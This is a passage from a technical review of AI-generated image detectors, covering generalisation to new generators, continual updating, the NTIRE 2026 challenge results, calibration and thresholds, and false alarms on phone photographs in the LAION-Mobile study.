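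The averages don't show two drops in performance: a small one on the group of generators that included GLIDE and Latent Diffusion, and a larger one on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 and DeepFloyd IF. The larger drop is surprising because the training data already included Latent Diffusion, which leaves traces similar to Stable Diffusion's. But AI-GenBench provides only 4,000 training images per generator and blurs, resizes and compresses the test images, which may have hidden much of the similarity.

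The detectors' performance did not drop comparably on the last group, which contained Stable Diffusion XL, DALL·E 3 and FLUX.1, even though FLUX.1 came out 16 months after the newest generator in the training data. By then the detectors had trained on 32 generators, including several versions of Stable Diffusion. A change in generation technique evidently affects detection more than the passage of time, at least when a detector's training data are kept up to date.

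Detectors that aren't updated after training do much worse. For *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection* (2026), Wang, Lan and colleagues trained existing detectors only on ProGAN and tested them on 27 generators in date order. The table gives the accuracy of three detectors on some of these generators. CNNSpot is the ResNet-50 detector from 2019, UnivFD uses a frozen CLIP backbone, and NPR uses differences between neighbouring pixels.

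| Generator | Released | File format | CNNSpot | UnivFD | NPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | October 2017 | PNG | 99.7% | 99.8% | 100% |
| BigGAN | September 2018 | PNG | 69.3% | 94.5% | 76.9% |
| StyleGAN2 | December 2019 | PNG | 80.9% | 70.8% | 98.4% |
| DDPM | June 2020 | PNG | 50.7% | 67.3% | 99.3% |
| ADM | May 2021 | PNG | 50.2% | 53.5% | 84.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | April 2022 | PNG | 52.2% | 51.9% | 83.7% |
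| Stable Diffusion XL | July 2023 | JPEG | 49.6% | 65.1% | 49.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | February 2024 | PNG | 49.9% | 50.1% | 83.0% |
| FLUX.1 | August 2024 | PNG | 49.1% | 50.0% | 82.9% |

CNNSpot's accuracy fell abruptly to chance on DDPM, an early diffusion model, and stayed there on later generators. NPR was still about 83% accurate on FLUX.1, which is almost seven years newer than NPR's training data, but it failed on Stable Diffusion XL, which is a year older than FLUX.1.

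The file format is probably why NPR's accuracy was about 49% on all four sets of JPEGs in this benchmark. Wang, Lan and colleagues conclude that compression removed the fine traces that NPR needs. Lost traces can't fully explain the result, however. With equal numbers of real and generated images, a detector with no evidence would have an average precision of about 50%, and one that ranked every real image above every generated image would have about 31%. NPR's was between 37% and 42%, so it tended to give real images the higher scores, which points to a difference in processing between the two classes.

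UnivFD had the opposite strengths, with an average precision of 91% on the compressed Stable Diffusion XL images but only 55% on the uncompressed FLUX.1 images. In this comparison, the traces that carried over best to new generators were also those most affected by compression. The argument for a universal detector depends on a trace that both carries over to new generators and survives compression. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) likewise reports that detectors with published accuracies above 95% become much less reliable under practical conditions.

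Both of these date-ordered tests end in August 2024. Most published detectors did little better than chance on images from the newer generators that Ding and colleagues collected.

### What a few labelled images can repair

Once a new generator is known, a detector's operator can collect images from it. The simplest way to use them is to adjust the detector's threshold. For ConvNeXt-Base in Thakur and colleagues' test, this could have recovered perhaps 8 of the 21 lost points, but the detector would have flagged many more real images as AI-generated. Ten images would give only a rough estimate of the right threshold, since a recall of 85% measured on ten images has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Moving the threshold also doesn't improve how the detector ranks images.

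Further training can improve the order. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fleet*, adapted a detector built on the transformer DINOv3 to each of 64 generators separately, using one, five or ten labelled examples. These are the averages:

| Labelled examples | Recall, new generator | Human-made images correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.1% | 97.9% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 88.2% | 97.1% |

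With one example, the detector only roughly matched the best unadapted detector in the comparison, which had a recall of 76.6%. Ten examples helped considerably, but not equally for every generator. Recall on ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 was still only 73.1%.

Besides the new examples, the method reuses a store of older training images. When Wang, Liu and colleagues cut this store to 20, accuracy fell by 13.9 points. The detector still recognised its original generators almost perfectly, so the smaller store mainly made the new generator harder to learn.

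Other detectors get worse at recognizing images from earlier generators when they are trained on a new one. Wang, Lan and colleagues updated a CLIP-based detector on 13 generators in turn, using between 100 and 1,000 training images for each. Simple fine-tuning gave nearly perfect accuracy on the latest generator, but by the end, accuracy on the earlier ones had fallen by an average of 23 points, and the overall average was 73.9%. Retraining from scratch on all the data gave 96.0%, but that requires keeping every image and repeating the whole training run for each update. Their method, which stores 500 old images and limits how much the weights can change, reached 92.3%.

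Adaptation also can't help if the detector's frozen backbone discards the new generator's trace. It can't start until somebody has noticed the new generator and obtained images known to come from it. Thakur and colleagues tested how detectors perform before then, when a person can get past a detector by switching to a newer generator.

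## Training methods meant to carry over to new generators

To help detectors work on images from new generators, developers have changed the training images, the pretrained network they start from, and how they update a finished detector.

### Thousands of generators

The most direct remedy is to train on more generators. Park and Owens wrote a program that went through the text-to-image models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, starting with the most downloaded. It generated about 400 images from each of 4,763 models. All of these models appear to use latent diffusion, and many are versions of Stable Diffusion adapted to particular uses. Park and Owens added 19 hand-picked models of more varied kinds, including several GANs, with an average of about 41,000 images from each.

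Training on many variations of Stable Diffusion can help a detector recognize images from other kinds of generator. Park and Owens added only latent diffusion models to their training set, yet the gains were largest on unfamiliar types, such as GANs and diffusion models that work directly on pixels. They suggest that each model contributes its own subjects, image processing or small changes in design. A detector trained on a thousand such combinations has less to gain from the quirks of any one of them.

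A thousand randomly chosen models also made better training data than the ten most popular ones, whatever the number of images. The type of generator mattered too. On commercial generators, a detector trained on images from the 19 hand-picked models did about as well as one trained on more than twice as many images from the 4,763 others. Training on both sets worked better than training on either alone.

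The best detector had an average precision of 98.7% and an accuracy of 89.2% on 21 generators left out of the training data. Park and Owens consider its error rate too high for many critical uses. Most of their training images come from models related to Stable Diffusion, and no training set can include images made with future techniques.

### When more generators start to hurt

Qin and colleagues argue that adding generators helps at first and then does harm, a pattern they call "benefit then conflict". Their explanation is that generated images become more varied as the number of sources grows, while real images don't. For any one measurement of an image,

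total variance = average variance within each generator + variance of the generators' averages

Suppose a measurement has a variance of 1 within each generator's images and averages 2 for one generator and 4 for another. The total variance is the variance within generators plus the variance between their averages, or 1 + 1 = 2. Adding two more generators that average 0 and 6 raises it to 1 + 5 = 6. If real images average 0, the measurement no longer separates them from the images of the new generator that also averages 0.

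The team checked this with sets of 8,000 real and 8,000 generated images, drawing the generated ones from one, two, four or eight generators. The spread of the generated images grew with the number of generators, while that of the real images hardly changed.

Their remedy, GAPL, describes every image in terms of a few fixed patterns, called prototypes. It first trains a small network to reduce CLIP's output for each image to 128 numbers, using 6,000 real images and 2,000 each from ProGAN, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Midjourney. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these numbers vary most. The 32 strongest directions for real images and the 32 strongest for generated ones become the prototypes. In a second stage, GAPL compares each new image with all 64 prototypes and replaces its 128 numbers with a weighted average of the prototypes, giving more weight to those it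 resembles. This limits how widely the results can vary, however many generators there are. The second stage also trains small LoRA additions to CLIP's weights.

GAPL, trained on 550,000 images from Park and Owens's collection, averaged 90.4% accuracy on six test collections. Park and Owens's own detector, trained on about ten times as many images, averaged 86.9%. On Chameleon, however, the older detector did better, scoring 77.5% to GAPL's 71.0%.

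The LoRA training accounts for most of GAPL's accuracy. On four of the collections, LoRA alone gave 88.5%, adding random prototypes gave 90.4%, and using GAPL's own prototypes gave 95.5%. Limiting the spread doesn't guarantee that the classes separate, because halving all 128 numbers would cut the variance to a quarter and leave real and generated images just as mixed. Qin and colleagues say it is unclear how GAPL would handle generators based on fundamentally new techniques.

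### Making each fake from a real photograph

A developer can also make each fake from a real photograph, so that the two differ little except for the generator's trace. DRCT, a method from 2024, uses a diffusion model to turn both real and generated images into noise and then reconstruct them as near copies. When Qin and colleagues tested the ConvNeXt-Base version of DRCT, it had the highest accuracy of any detector on Chameleon, 79.8%, but scored about 50% on GAN images and on Park and Owens's test set.

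Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, object that DRCT is slow and that the generated images it starts from have no real counterparts. Their own method skips the diffusion steps:

fake = decoder(encoder(photograph))

The team passed 179,257 photographs through the autoencoder of the original Latent Diffusion model and trained a ResNet-50 to separate the copies from the originals. Images made from a prompt go through the same decoder, so the detector should catch them too. In the version shown below, each photograph and its copy appeared in the same training batch, with identical crops.

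The detector of Corvi and colleagues is a useful comparison because it has the same type of network and similar real photographs, but its training fakes came from text prompts. These are the shares of images that each detector classified correctly, before and after random compression, resizing, blur and colour changes:

| Test images | Corvi, untouched | Paired, untouched | Corvi, altered | Paired, altered |
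|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 100.0% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| Stable Diffusion | 99.7% | 99.6% | 77.8% | 88.1% |
| Midjourney | 96.9% | 99.4% | 50.5% | 72.4% |
| Kandinsky | 99.9% | 99.6% | 59.2% | 68.6% |
| Playground | 82.1% | 99.5% | 24.3% | 76.4% |
| PixArt-α | 100% | 100% | 64.4% | 86.1% |
| Latent Consistency | 99.6% | 100% | 58.3% | 91.1% |

The biggest gain was on Playground, whose decoder is closely related to the one used in training but whose denoising network is three times as large. A detector trained only on the decoder's trace should be little affected by the size of the denoising network.

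Pairing also removed a shortcut, which was to treat signs of shrinking as evidence that an image was real. Corvi and colleagues' generated training images were all 256 × 256 pixels, while many of the real ones were larger. Their augmentation resized random crops to 256 × 256, so it shrank only real images. When Sundara Rajan and colleagues shrank Stable Diffusion images, the scores from Corvi and colleagues' detector fell sharply, while those from the paired detector fell much more gradually.

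Training the detector may not require photographs. The team repeated the training with 100,000 abstract pictures drawn by short graphics programs and autoencoder copies of those pictures. The resulting detector caught at least 98% of the untouched fakes from all six sources, but it wrongly flagged 15% of the real images. Its ResNet-50 had been pretrained on ImageNet, so photographs still played some part in its training.

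The method's main weakness is its dependence on the decoder. The paired detector caught only 25.9% of images from FLUX.1-dev, which uses a 16-channel latent, while most versions of Stable Diffusion use four channels. The pairs were also imperfectly matched, because some of the original photographs had marks of WebP compression that their copies didn't fully reproduce. Heavy WebP compression made the detector more likely to classify a fake as real.

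*A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* describes B-Free, which restores the diffusion steps when making training images. It uses Stable Diffusion 2.1 to redraw each of 51,517 photographs, with the photograph guiding the result. It also repaints parts of the pictures, sometimes replacing an object with one of a different kind. This produces 309,102 generated images. The detector is a DINOv2 transformer that works on large crops without resizing them.

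The B-Free team trained the detector on several kinds of fakes and tested each version on seven generators and three collections from social media:

| Training fakes | AUC, average | Balanced accuracy, average | AUC, FLUX | Balanced accuracy, FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made from a written description | 0.935 | 61.9% | 0.946 | 51.5% |
| Autoencoder copies | 0.946 | 80.7% | 0.982 | 64.0% |
| Redrawn copies | 0.947 | 81.4% | 0.954 | 59.4% |
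| Redrawn copies, some repainted | 0.980 | 92.2% | 0.987 | 87.5% |
| Same, with more kinds of repainting | 0.993 | 96.4% | 0.993 | 92.3% |

Adding the diffusion steps made little difference on average, but repainting helped a lot. The better training data mostly made the scores fit the usual threshold of 0.5 better. For example, the version trained on autoencoder copies already ranked FLUX images almost perfectly, but its balanced accuracy on them at that threshold was only 64%.

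Park and Owens, by contrast, found that matching the subjects of their real and generated images made almost no difference. The two results are compatible because Park and Owens matched images only through captions, the least effective method in the B-Free tests, and had far more varied data.

B-Free did less well on a wider range of images. In Qin and colleagues' comparison, it scored 94.9% on Synthbuster but about 81% on both the GAN collection and Park and Owens's test set. All its training fakes come from Stable Diffusion 2.1, so it may still miss traces that generator doesn't leave.

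### Starting from a larger pretrained network

UnivFD, which Ojha, Li and Lee introduced in 2023, keeps its CLIP backbone frozen so that training on ProGAN images can't tune the backbone's features to ProGAN's trace. With features tuned that way, the detector would classify any image without the trace as real. The classifier on top is either a linear layer or a rule that gives each image the label of the most similar examples.

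This helped, but the size of the improvement depends on the test. In *Leveraging Arbitrary Data Sources for AI-Generated Image Detection Without Sacrificing Generalization*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors trained on GAN images on 15 generators. UnivFD had an average precision of 90.5%, compared with 75.6% for the 2019 ResNet-50 detector. In the tests by Wang, Lan and colleagues, UnivFD's accuracy was 88.5% on GANs and face swaps but only 60.8% on 19 diffusion models. The two studies differ even on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images from GenImage, with average precisions of 86.0% and 68.1%. This may be because the teams prepared the images slightly differently.

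Some later methods keep the encoder frozen but process its output further. A method by He and colleagues trains a small network to compress and rebuild the encoder's outputs for one class only, such as real images. The network makes larger errors when rebuilding the other class, and a classifier uses these errors to separate the two. This raised the average precision over the same 15 generators to 94.2%.

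A detector can also be built without generated training images. In *Detecting Generated Images by Fitting Natural Image Distributions*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025) make a small change to an image, such as a slight shift or rotation, and measure how much the output of a self-supervised encoder changes. The encoder learned from natural images to ignore such changes, so a large difference suggests that the image is generated. This avoids collecting images from each new generator, which can be expensive or impossible when a company hasn't released its model. But in the team's plots, images from newer generators are closer to natural ones, and the researchers had to add a further trained step to separate the two.

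DINOv3, which was pretrained without captions, has since become a popular alternative to CLIP. Ant International compared four large encoders for a 2026 competition and chose the 7-billion-parameter version of DINOv3. The company found that larger networks and larger input images consistently improved results.

### Updating without forgetting

Wang, Lan and colleagues' method for updating a detector without losing the old generators begins with an estimate of how much an update harms earlier training. If the update moves a single weight by d, and the loss on the old images curves upwards with curvature c around the old value, that loss rises by about

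½ × c × d²

With c = 10 and d = 0.2, the rise is 0.2. Moving the weight only a tenth as far reduces it to 0.002. The method therefore penalises changes to weights where the curvature is high, and then averages the detector from before the update with the one from after it:

final weights = (T − 1)/T × old weights + 1/T × new weights

T is the number of generators learned so far, so at the tenth generator, the final weights move only a tenth of the way towards the new ones. The formula for the harm holds only for small changes, but the averaging worked well in practice. The team updated the detector whenever its accuracy on a new generator fell below 90%. After 13 updates, the curvature penalty alone gave an average accuracy of 79.1%. Adding stronger augmentation raised this to 81.4%, and averaging the weights raised it further to 91.0%. Replaying old images completed the method and brought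 accuracy to 92.3%.

A much simpler method, replaying a tenth of the earlier training data with no penalty or averaging, came close to the full method. It ended at 90.7%, although the gap had been several points wider for most of the sequence. The full method's average accuracy fell from 96.2% to 87.4% after the update for Stable Diffusion 2.1, the first generator in the sequence whose images were JPEGs, so the change in file format may have caused more forgetting than the change of generator.

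### The NTIRE 2026 challenge

The largest recent test of these ideas is a competition that Gushchin and colleagues organised for a computer-vision conference in 2026. It had 511 participants, and 20 teams submitted valid final entries. The organisers assembled 108,750 real images and 185,750 generated ones from 42 generators released between 2022 and 2026.

In an attempt to remove the usual shortcuts, each prompt was based on a description of a real image, and real and generated images were matched in size, proportions and JPEG quality. The test sets never contained both a real image and its generated counterpart, because teams could have gained an advantage by comparing them.

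The official training images came from 20 openly available generators. The organisers kept the closed commercial generators and most of the best open ones for validation and testing. The final hidden test included Google's Nano Banana 2, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, ByteDance's Seedream 5 Lite and xAI's Grok Imagine.

Half of the test images, real and generated alike, went through one to five random alterations in a row. The competition used 36 kinds of alteration in all, from blur and JPEG to compression by neural networks and attacks designed to erase watermarks. The teams received code for 12 kinds, while the hidden test used 24. The organisers ranked the teams by their AUC on altered images, averaged over two test sets of 2,500 images each:

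| Place | Team | Main networks | AUC, untouched | AUC, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MICV | Six DINOv3 | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| 2 | Ant International | Two DINOv3 | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| 3 | TeleAI-TeleGuard | EVA-CLIP | 0.979 | 0.925 |
| 4 | INTSIG | Four DINOv3, one MetaCLIP 2 | 0.985 | 0.913 |
| 5 | vincentlc | SigLIP 2 | 0.953 | 0.873 |
| 6 | UESTC | Two CLIP, two SigLIP | 0.973 | 0.868 |
| 7 | Reagvis Labs | Six, mostly CLIP and similar | 0.945 | 0.860 |
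| 8 | PSU | Seven, including ConvNeXt-Large | 0.923 | 0.841 |
| 9 | Shallow Real | One DINOv3 | 0.995 | 0.834 |

EVA-CLIP, MetaCLIP 2 and SigLIP are, like CLIP, large networks pretrained on images with captions.

The winning team fine-tuned its six networks on millions of images and averaged their outputs. It trained them first on images with single alterations and then on images with increasingly severe combinations. Training took about eight hours on 32 A100 graphics processors.

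The runner-up combined two 7-billion-parameter networks, one for larger images and one trained on a wider range of alterations. Together they processed 2.21 images a second on an A100 GPU, or about 191,000 a day. Checking 1.8 billion images a day, the lowest estimate for the major social media platforms, would take more than 9,000 A100s.

The generators held back for testing weren't entirely new to the leading teams. The winner added its own training images from Z-Image, Nano Banana Pro, Seedream and GPT-Image, and the tests included these models or closely related ones. The runner-up also trained on Z-Image. Their scores therefore partly reflect how well they guessed which generators to collect images from.

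The ninth-placed team's result is better evidence that training on older generators can carry over. The team used only the official training images and Park and Owens's collection, neither of which includes images from the newest commercial generators. Its single DINOv3 network reached an AUC of 0.995 on unaltered images. On altered images, the AUC fell to 0.834, even though the team had used the official alteration code in training. Alterations evidently hurt this detector more than new generators did.

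### What the ranking says about convolution

None of the top six teams describes using a convolutional network. The seventh-placed entry included a small one, which contributed about 9% of the combined score before the final conversion to a probability. The eighth included two frozen convolutional networks, ConvNeXt-Large and EfficientNetV2-L.

ConvNeXt's inclusion in that entry is weak evidence of how good it was, because the team weighted its seven networks in proportion to their AUCs, which makes the weights nearly equal. If six networks had an AUC of 0.85 and the seventh did no better than chance (an AUC of 0.5), the seventh would still get 9% of the vote, compared with 14% with equal weights. The sixth-placed team tested ConvNeXt against seven other types of network and chose CLIP and SigLIP, but published no scores from that comparison.

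The ranking also can't show that transformers are better at detection, because the leading entries had much larger networks, more pretraining and more training images than the entries that used convolution, and they fine-tuned their backbones instead of freezing them. Differences in training can matter a lot even with the same type of backbone, since the entries built entirely on DINOv3 finished first, second and last among the top nine.

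Qin and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training several general-purpose networks on the same images. Across four test collections, the Swin transformer averaged 89.7%, ConvNeXt 86.2%, ResNet 73.3% and a CLIP transformer 73.2%. ConvNeXt therefore scored between the two transformers. It was slightly ahead of Swin on GAN images, and most of its deficit came from Synthbuster, where it scored 70.8% to Swin's 80.2%.

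ConvNeXt and a small transformer also performed about equally well in Park and Owens's tests. Convolution itself doesn't look like a serious handicap, but no team in the top nine reported fine-tuning a convolutional network on the scale of the winning entry. A natural test would be to fine-tune the ConvNeXt versions trained to imitate a 7-billion-parameter transformer.

### What the AUC leaves out

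The organisers chose AUC so that teams could submit scores without picking a threshold, but anyone using the detector has to pick one. If the scores for real and generated images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.972 means their averages are about 2.7 standard deviations apart. A threshold that wrongly flags 5% of real images would then catch about 86% of generated ones, and one that wrongly flags 1% would catch about 65%. For untouched images, where the AUC was 0.997, the 1% threshold would catch about 94%.

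These figures assume that the operator has found the right threshold for the images, which the B-Free results show can be difficult. The competition also calculated AUC separately for untouched and altered images, so neither figure would reveal an alteration that lowered all scores alike. A website receives both kinds mixed together, and its operator often can't tell which images have been altered.

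## Thresholds and false alarms on real photographs

A detector with a low false positive rate can still be wrong about most of the images it flags. Suppose a website receives 100,000 images, of which 1% are AI-generated. The ConvNeXt-Base detector that Thakur and colleagues trained on artworks caught 97.3% of the images from the generators in its training data, but only 55.6% of those from a newer one. Its false positive rate was 2.7% in both tests. If it did equally well on the website, it would flag these images:

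| | Known generators | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images flagged, out of 1,000 | 973 | 556 |
| Human-made images flagged, out of 99,000 | 2,673 | 2,673 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 17% |

Most of the flags are false alarms because the base rate, the share of images that are generated, is only 1%. If it were 50%, the detector would raise 1,350 false alarms, compared with 48,650 correct flags for the known generators or 27,800 for the new one. About 97% of its flags would be correct for the known generators and 95% for the new one. Generated images make up half of many test collections, so the share of correct flags in a published test can be far higher than on a website where generated images are rare.

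The same sum is quicker with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × recall / false positive rate

For the known generators, a flag multiplies the odds that an image is AI-generated by 97.3 / 2.7 = 36. Odds of 1 to 99 become 36 to 99, which is a 27% chance. For the new generator, the multiplier is only 21.

Passing the check is also weak evidence that an image is real when the generator is new. The detector would pass 96,771 of the 100,000 images, and 444 of those would be AI-generated. An image that passes has about a 0.5% chance of being generated, compared with 1% before the check.

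### What a score of 0.9 means

A detector is calibrated if its scores match the actual shares, so that about 90% of the images scoring 0.9 are AI-generated. Calibration always depends on the mix of images. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, show why by splitting the logit z of an ideally trained detector into two terms:

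z = ln(frequency among generated images / frequency among human-made images) + ln(generated share / human-made share)

The first term compares how often images like this one occur in each class. The second depends only on the mix in the training data, and is zero if the classes were equal in size or the developer weighted them equally. On the website, it should be ln(1/99) = −4.6. An image with a score of 0.9 has a logit of 2.2, and changing the second term from zero to −4.6 lowers the logit to −2.4. Even if the detector were perfectly calibrated on balanced data, that image would have only an 8% chance of being AI-generated on this website. It would need a score of 0.99 to have an even chance.

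Correcting for the base rate requires only an estimate of how common generated images are. A new generator also changes the first term, which is harder to correct. Yang and colleagues assume that the resulting error is about the same for every generated image, so subtracting a single number from all the logits can fix both problems. They choose the number that minimizes the sum of the two error rates on a small labelled sample from the new source. Another version of the method uses the overall shape of the score distribution instead of labels. Like moving the threshold, both versions leave the ranking of the images unchanged.

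A high score can also come from a software fault. The system in *Fusion Under Component Failure* combined five scores from three detectors, but its developers had never trained the combining step on cases with missing scores. When four of the five were missing and the fifth indicated a real photograph, the system gave the image a 99.85% chance of being AI-generated.

### Moving a threshold to another collection

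Researchers often use the threshold at which the share of human-made images wrongly flagged equals the share of generated images missed, called the equal-error rate. Thakur and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.53 for ConvNeXt-Base, which made the two rates nearly equal for the known generators, at about 2.7%. At the same threshold, the detector missed 44.4% of the images from the new generator.

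A lower threshold would bring both error rates on the new generator to an estimated 15%. On the website, this would raise correct flags from 556 to 850 and false alarms from 2,673 to 14,850, so only 5% of the flags would be right. An equal-error threshold treats the two error rates as equally important, which rarely makes sense when one class is 99 times larger.

A threshold of 0.5 also produces very different error rates in different detectors. When Gushchin and colleagues retrained existing detectors on their REALIS dataset, the average false positive rate at 0.5 was 16%. Three of the detectors flagged less than 1% of real images, while Effort flagged 52–59%. Another detector, LASTED, had an AUC of 0.81 on the hardest test images but detected only 12% of the generated ones, because nearly all images of both kinds scored below 0.5.

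The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of photograph. Gushchin and colleagues used an automatic program to rate how attractive images were. On average, detectors wrongly flagged 8.8% of the real images in the lowest-rated fifth and 16.0% in the highest-rated fifth. Skilled photographers may therefore be at greater risk of false accusation.

Because false positives depend only on human-made images, a developer can set the threshold without any generated ones. *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) does this with 5,000 authentic images. To limit false positives to 5%, it sorts their scores from lowest to highest and uses the 4,751st as the threshold, which leaves 249 above it. The general rule for n images and a limit ρ is to take the score at position

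j = (n + 1) × (1 − ρ), rounded up

If future photographs come from the same mix as the 5,000 used to set the threshold, each has at most a 5% chance of scoring above it. For a limit of 1%, the rule needs at least 99 photographs. With fewer, j is larger than n, so the detector never flags anything.

Under this rule, a new kind of photograph can raise the false positive rate, but a new generator can't. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* set thresholds for the same detector from three sets of real images. The first contained only photographs, the second added paintings, screenshots and similar images, and the third also included photographs from social platforms. With one of the backbones tested, the false positive rate ranged from 4.1% to 7.6% depending on the set, and recall from 84.4% to 90.2%.

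### LAION-Mobile

In September 2026, von Stryk and Keuper published LAION-Mobile, a large test of false alarms on phone photographs. Phones merge several exposures and clean up the result, often with neural networks, so their photographs may contain marks similar to those left by image generators. The position paper *Deepfakes* (2025), which Keuper also co-wrote, reported that most detectors became less accurate on iPhone images in a small trial.

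Von Stryk and Keuper started with re-LAION-5B, a public index of images on the web. They kept images larger than 1,024 × 1,024 pixels whose metadata named one of 36 phone manufacturers, and removed duplicates and dead links. Some of the remaining 1,035,208 images weren't photographs, because editing software can also write a phone's name into a file. They used three filters to screen these out, based on captions describing things like logos or documents, the tall shape of a screenshot, and missing camera settings. The filters removed 99,809 images, leaving 935,399. Apple phones took 68% of these and Samsung phones 22.5%.

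The researchers drew a random sample of 10,000 photographs, balanced by manufacturer. They could still download 9,171 of these and obtained valid scores for 9,115. They ran eleven published detectors with their original weights, plus their own variant of RIGID, one of the eleven, with a DINOv3 backbone. They tested DIRE on only 738 photographs because it is slow. To check their setup, they also repeated some published tests, and 18 of 25 results came within 0.05 of the published AUC.

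LAION-Mobile contains only real photographs, so it can't be used to set an equal-error threshold. Von Stryk and Keuper instead set two thresholds for each detector using other images. The first came from an older collection of real photographs and ProGAN images, all of which they had put through neural processing like a phone's. The second came from 10,000 images from the NTIRE 2026 competition dataset, 3,610 of them real. In the table, AUC and recall are for the competition images, and the last two columns show how many phone photographs each detector wrongly flagged.

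| Detector | AUC | Recall at 5% false positives | Phone photographs flagged, ProGAN threshold | Phone photographs flagged, competition threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIGID with DINOv3 | 0.624 | 6.5% | 97.7% | 63.3% |
| UnivFD | 0.600 | 10.3% | 0.2% | 39.1% |
| RIGID | 0.596 | 8.4% | 97.9% | 58.2% |
| AEROBLADE | 0.587 | 6.8% | 94.6% | 51.5% |
| CLIP-RB | 0.517 | 6.2% | 6.1% | 42.9% |
| IAPL | 0.505 | 13.5% | 2.1% | 89.3% |
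| DIRE | 0.500 | 0.0% | 79.7% | 79.7% |
| CNNDetection | 0.471 | 2.9% | 10.5% | 17.4% |
| Effort | 0.457 | 8.1% | 3.6% | 91.3% |
| Tiny-LaDeDa | 0.431 | 3.2% | 38.4% | 62.8% |
| NPR | 0.420 | 3.4% | 46.6% | 60.2% |
| AIDE | 0.417 | 2.8% | 44.6% | 83.1% |

Two convolutional detectors, NPR and the 2019 ResNet-50 detector CNNDetection, tended to give real images higher scores than generated ones, so their AUCs were below 0.5.

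UnivFD wrongly flagged 0.2% of the phone photographs at one threshold and 39.1% at the other. At the threshold with fewer false alarms, it caught almost none of the generated images from the competition.

### What the high false alarm rates show

An equal-error threshold gives any detector that barely separates the classes a high false alarm rate. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.60 means that the average scores for real and generated images are only 0.36 standard deviations apart. The equal-error threshold lies halfway between them, 0.18 standard deviations above the average for real images, so UnivFD should have flagged about 43% of the real images in the competition set. Bell curves seem to describe UnivFD's scores well, since they predict a recall of 10% at a 5% false positive rate, and the measured recall was 10.3%.

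UnivFD flagged 39.1% of phone photographs, slightly below this estimate, so phone photographs weren't especially difficult for it. The same is true of CLIP-RB and CNNDetection. The other nine detectors flagged more phone photographs than expected from their AUCs. NPR exceeded its expected rate by about 5 percentage points, while Effort and IAPL flagged around 90% instead of the expected half or so. These two do seem to respond to something in the phone photographs.

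The study can't show that the phones' processing is responsible, because it has no matching set of photographs from ordinary cameras and its three smaller comparison sets also came from phones. The phone photographs may also differ from the competition's real images in size or compression. Von Stryk and Keuper did compare phones with heavy neural processing to older phones with none. Two detectors flagged more photographs from the heavily processed group, four flagged fewer, and six showed no clear difference. Lighting made little difference for ten of the twelve detectors.

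Only 212 of the 675,816 photographs with a known phone model (0.03%) came from phones released in 2021 or later, and even the "heavy" group consists of models from 2018 to 2020. False alarm rates on current phones could be higher or lower. Metadata can be copied or forged, but the labels are less of a concern because LAION-5B, the original version of the index, dates from 2022 and so can contain few images from modern generators. Some of the photographs may have been edited, though.

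Von Stryk and Keuper conclude that none of the twelve detectors is fit for use. The recall column supports this best, since it doesn't depend on either equal-error threshold. With thresholds set to flag 5% of the competition's real images, no detector caught more than 13.5% of the generated ones, while random guessing would catch 5%. On a website where 1% of images are generated, fewer than 3% of the images flagged by the best detector would be generated.

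The result doesn't extend to every current detector. The twelve don't include B-Free, any of the leading competition entries, or the detector that Park and Owens trained on thousands of generators. The top two competition entries reached an AUC of 0.997 on untouched test images, which were probably harder than the 10,000 images that von Stryk and Keuper used. Those 10,000 probably came from the competition's training set, which includes images from generators as old as Stable Diffusion 1.4. In both, 36% of the images are real, whereas Gushchin and colleagues, who organised the competition, made its validation and test sets half real. The competitors would have been familiar with the training images, but von Stryk and Keuper deliberately used no retrained versions of the detectors. How often the strongest detectors flag ordinary phone photographs remains to be tested.

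### Thresholds for an art market, a newsroom and a platform

The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If the probability that an image is AI-generated is p, flagging it is worthwhile when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

This p must already account for the base rate. Suppose an online art market considers a false accusation 20 times as harmful as a missed fake, and 5% of its pictures are AI-generated. It should flag a picture only when p is above 20/21, or about 95%. Suppose a newsroom considers a missed fake 10 times as harmful as an unnecessary check, and 10% of the pictures people send in are generated. It should check any picture with p above 1/11, or about 9%. For a detector calibrated on balanced data, these thresholds correspond to scores of 0.997 and 0.47.

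Thakur and colleagues likewise recommend a very low false positive rate for deciding who made an artwork, and higher recall for news verification or fraud screening. Their CLIP and ConvNeXt-Base detectors detected almost equal shares of the new generator's images, but CLIP flagged 0.19% of human artworks, compared with 2.7% for ConvNeXt-Base. In an art market with 10,000 pictures, 5% of them generated, CLIP would wrongly flag about 18 human works and ConvNeXt-Base about 257.

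ConvNeXt-Base might be more useful to a newsroom at the lower threshold, where both error rates are about 15%. If 20 of 200 submitted pictures were generated, it would catch 17 of them and raise 27 false alarms, compared with 11 caught and 5 false alarms at the original threshold. The staff would have 28 more pictures to check and would find 6 more fakes, which may well be worth the time if they can resolve a false alarm with just a phone call to the photographer.

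A large platform can't check its flags this way. If it received 1.8 billion images a day, a false positive rate of 1% would produce about 18 million false alarms. At 490 images an hour, the speed of the volunteers in Pavão's experiment, it would take about 4,600 people working eight-hour days to review them. The platform therefore needs a false positive rate far below 1%, or a response that does little harm when a flag is wrong, such as sending the image to a slower and more accurate detector.

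### Recall at a 1% false positive rate

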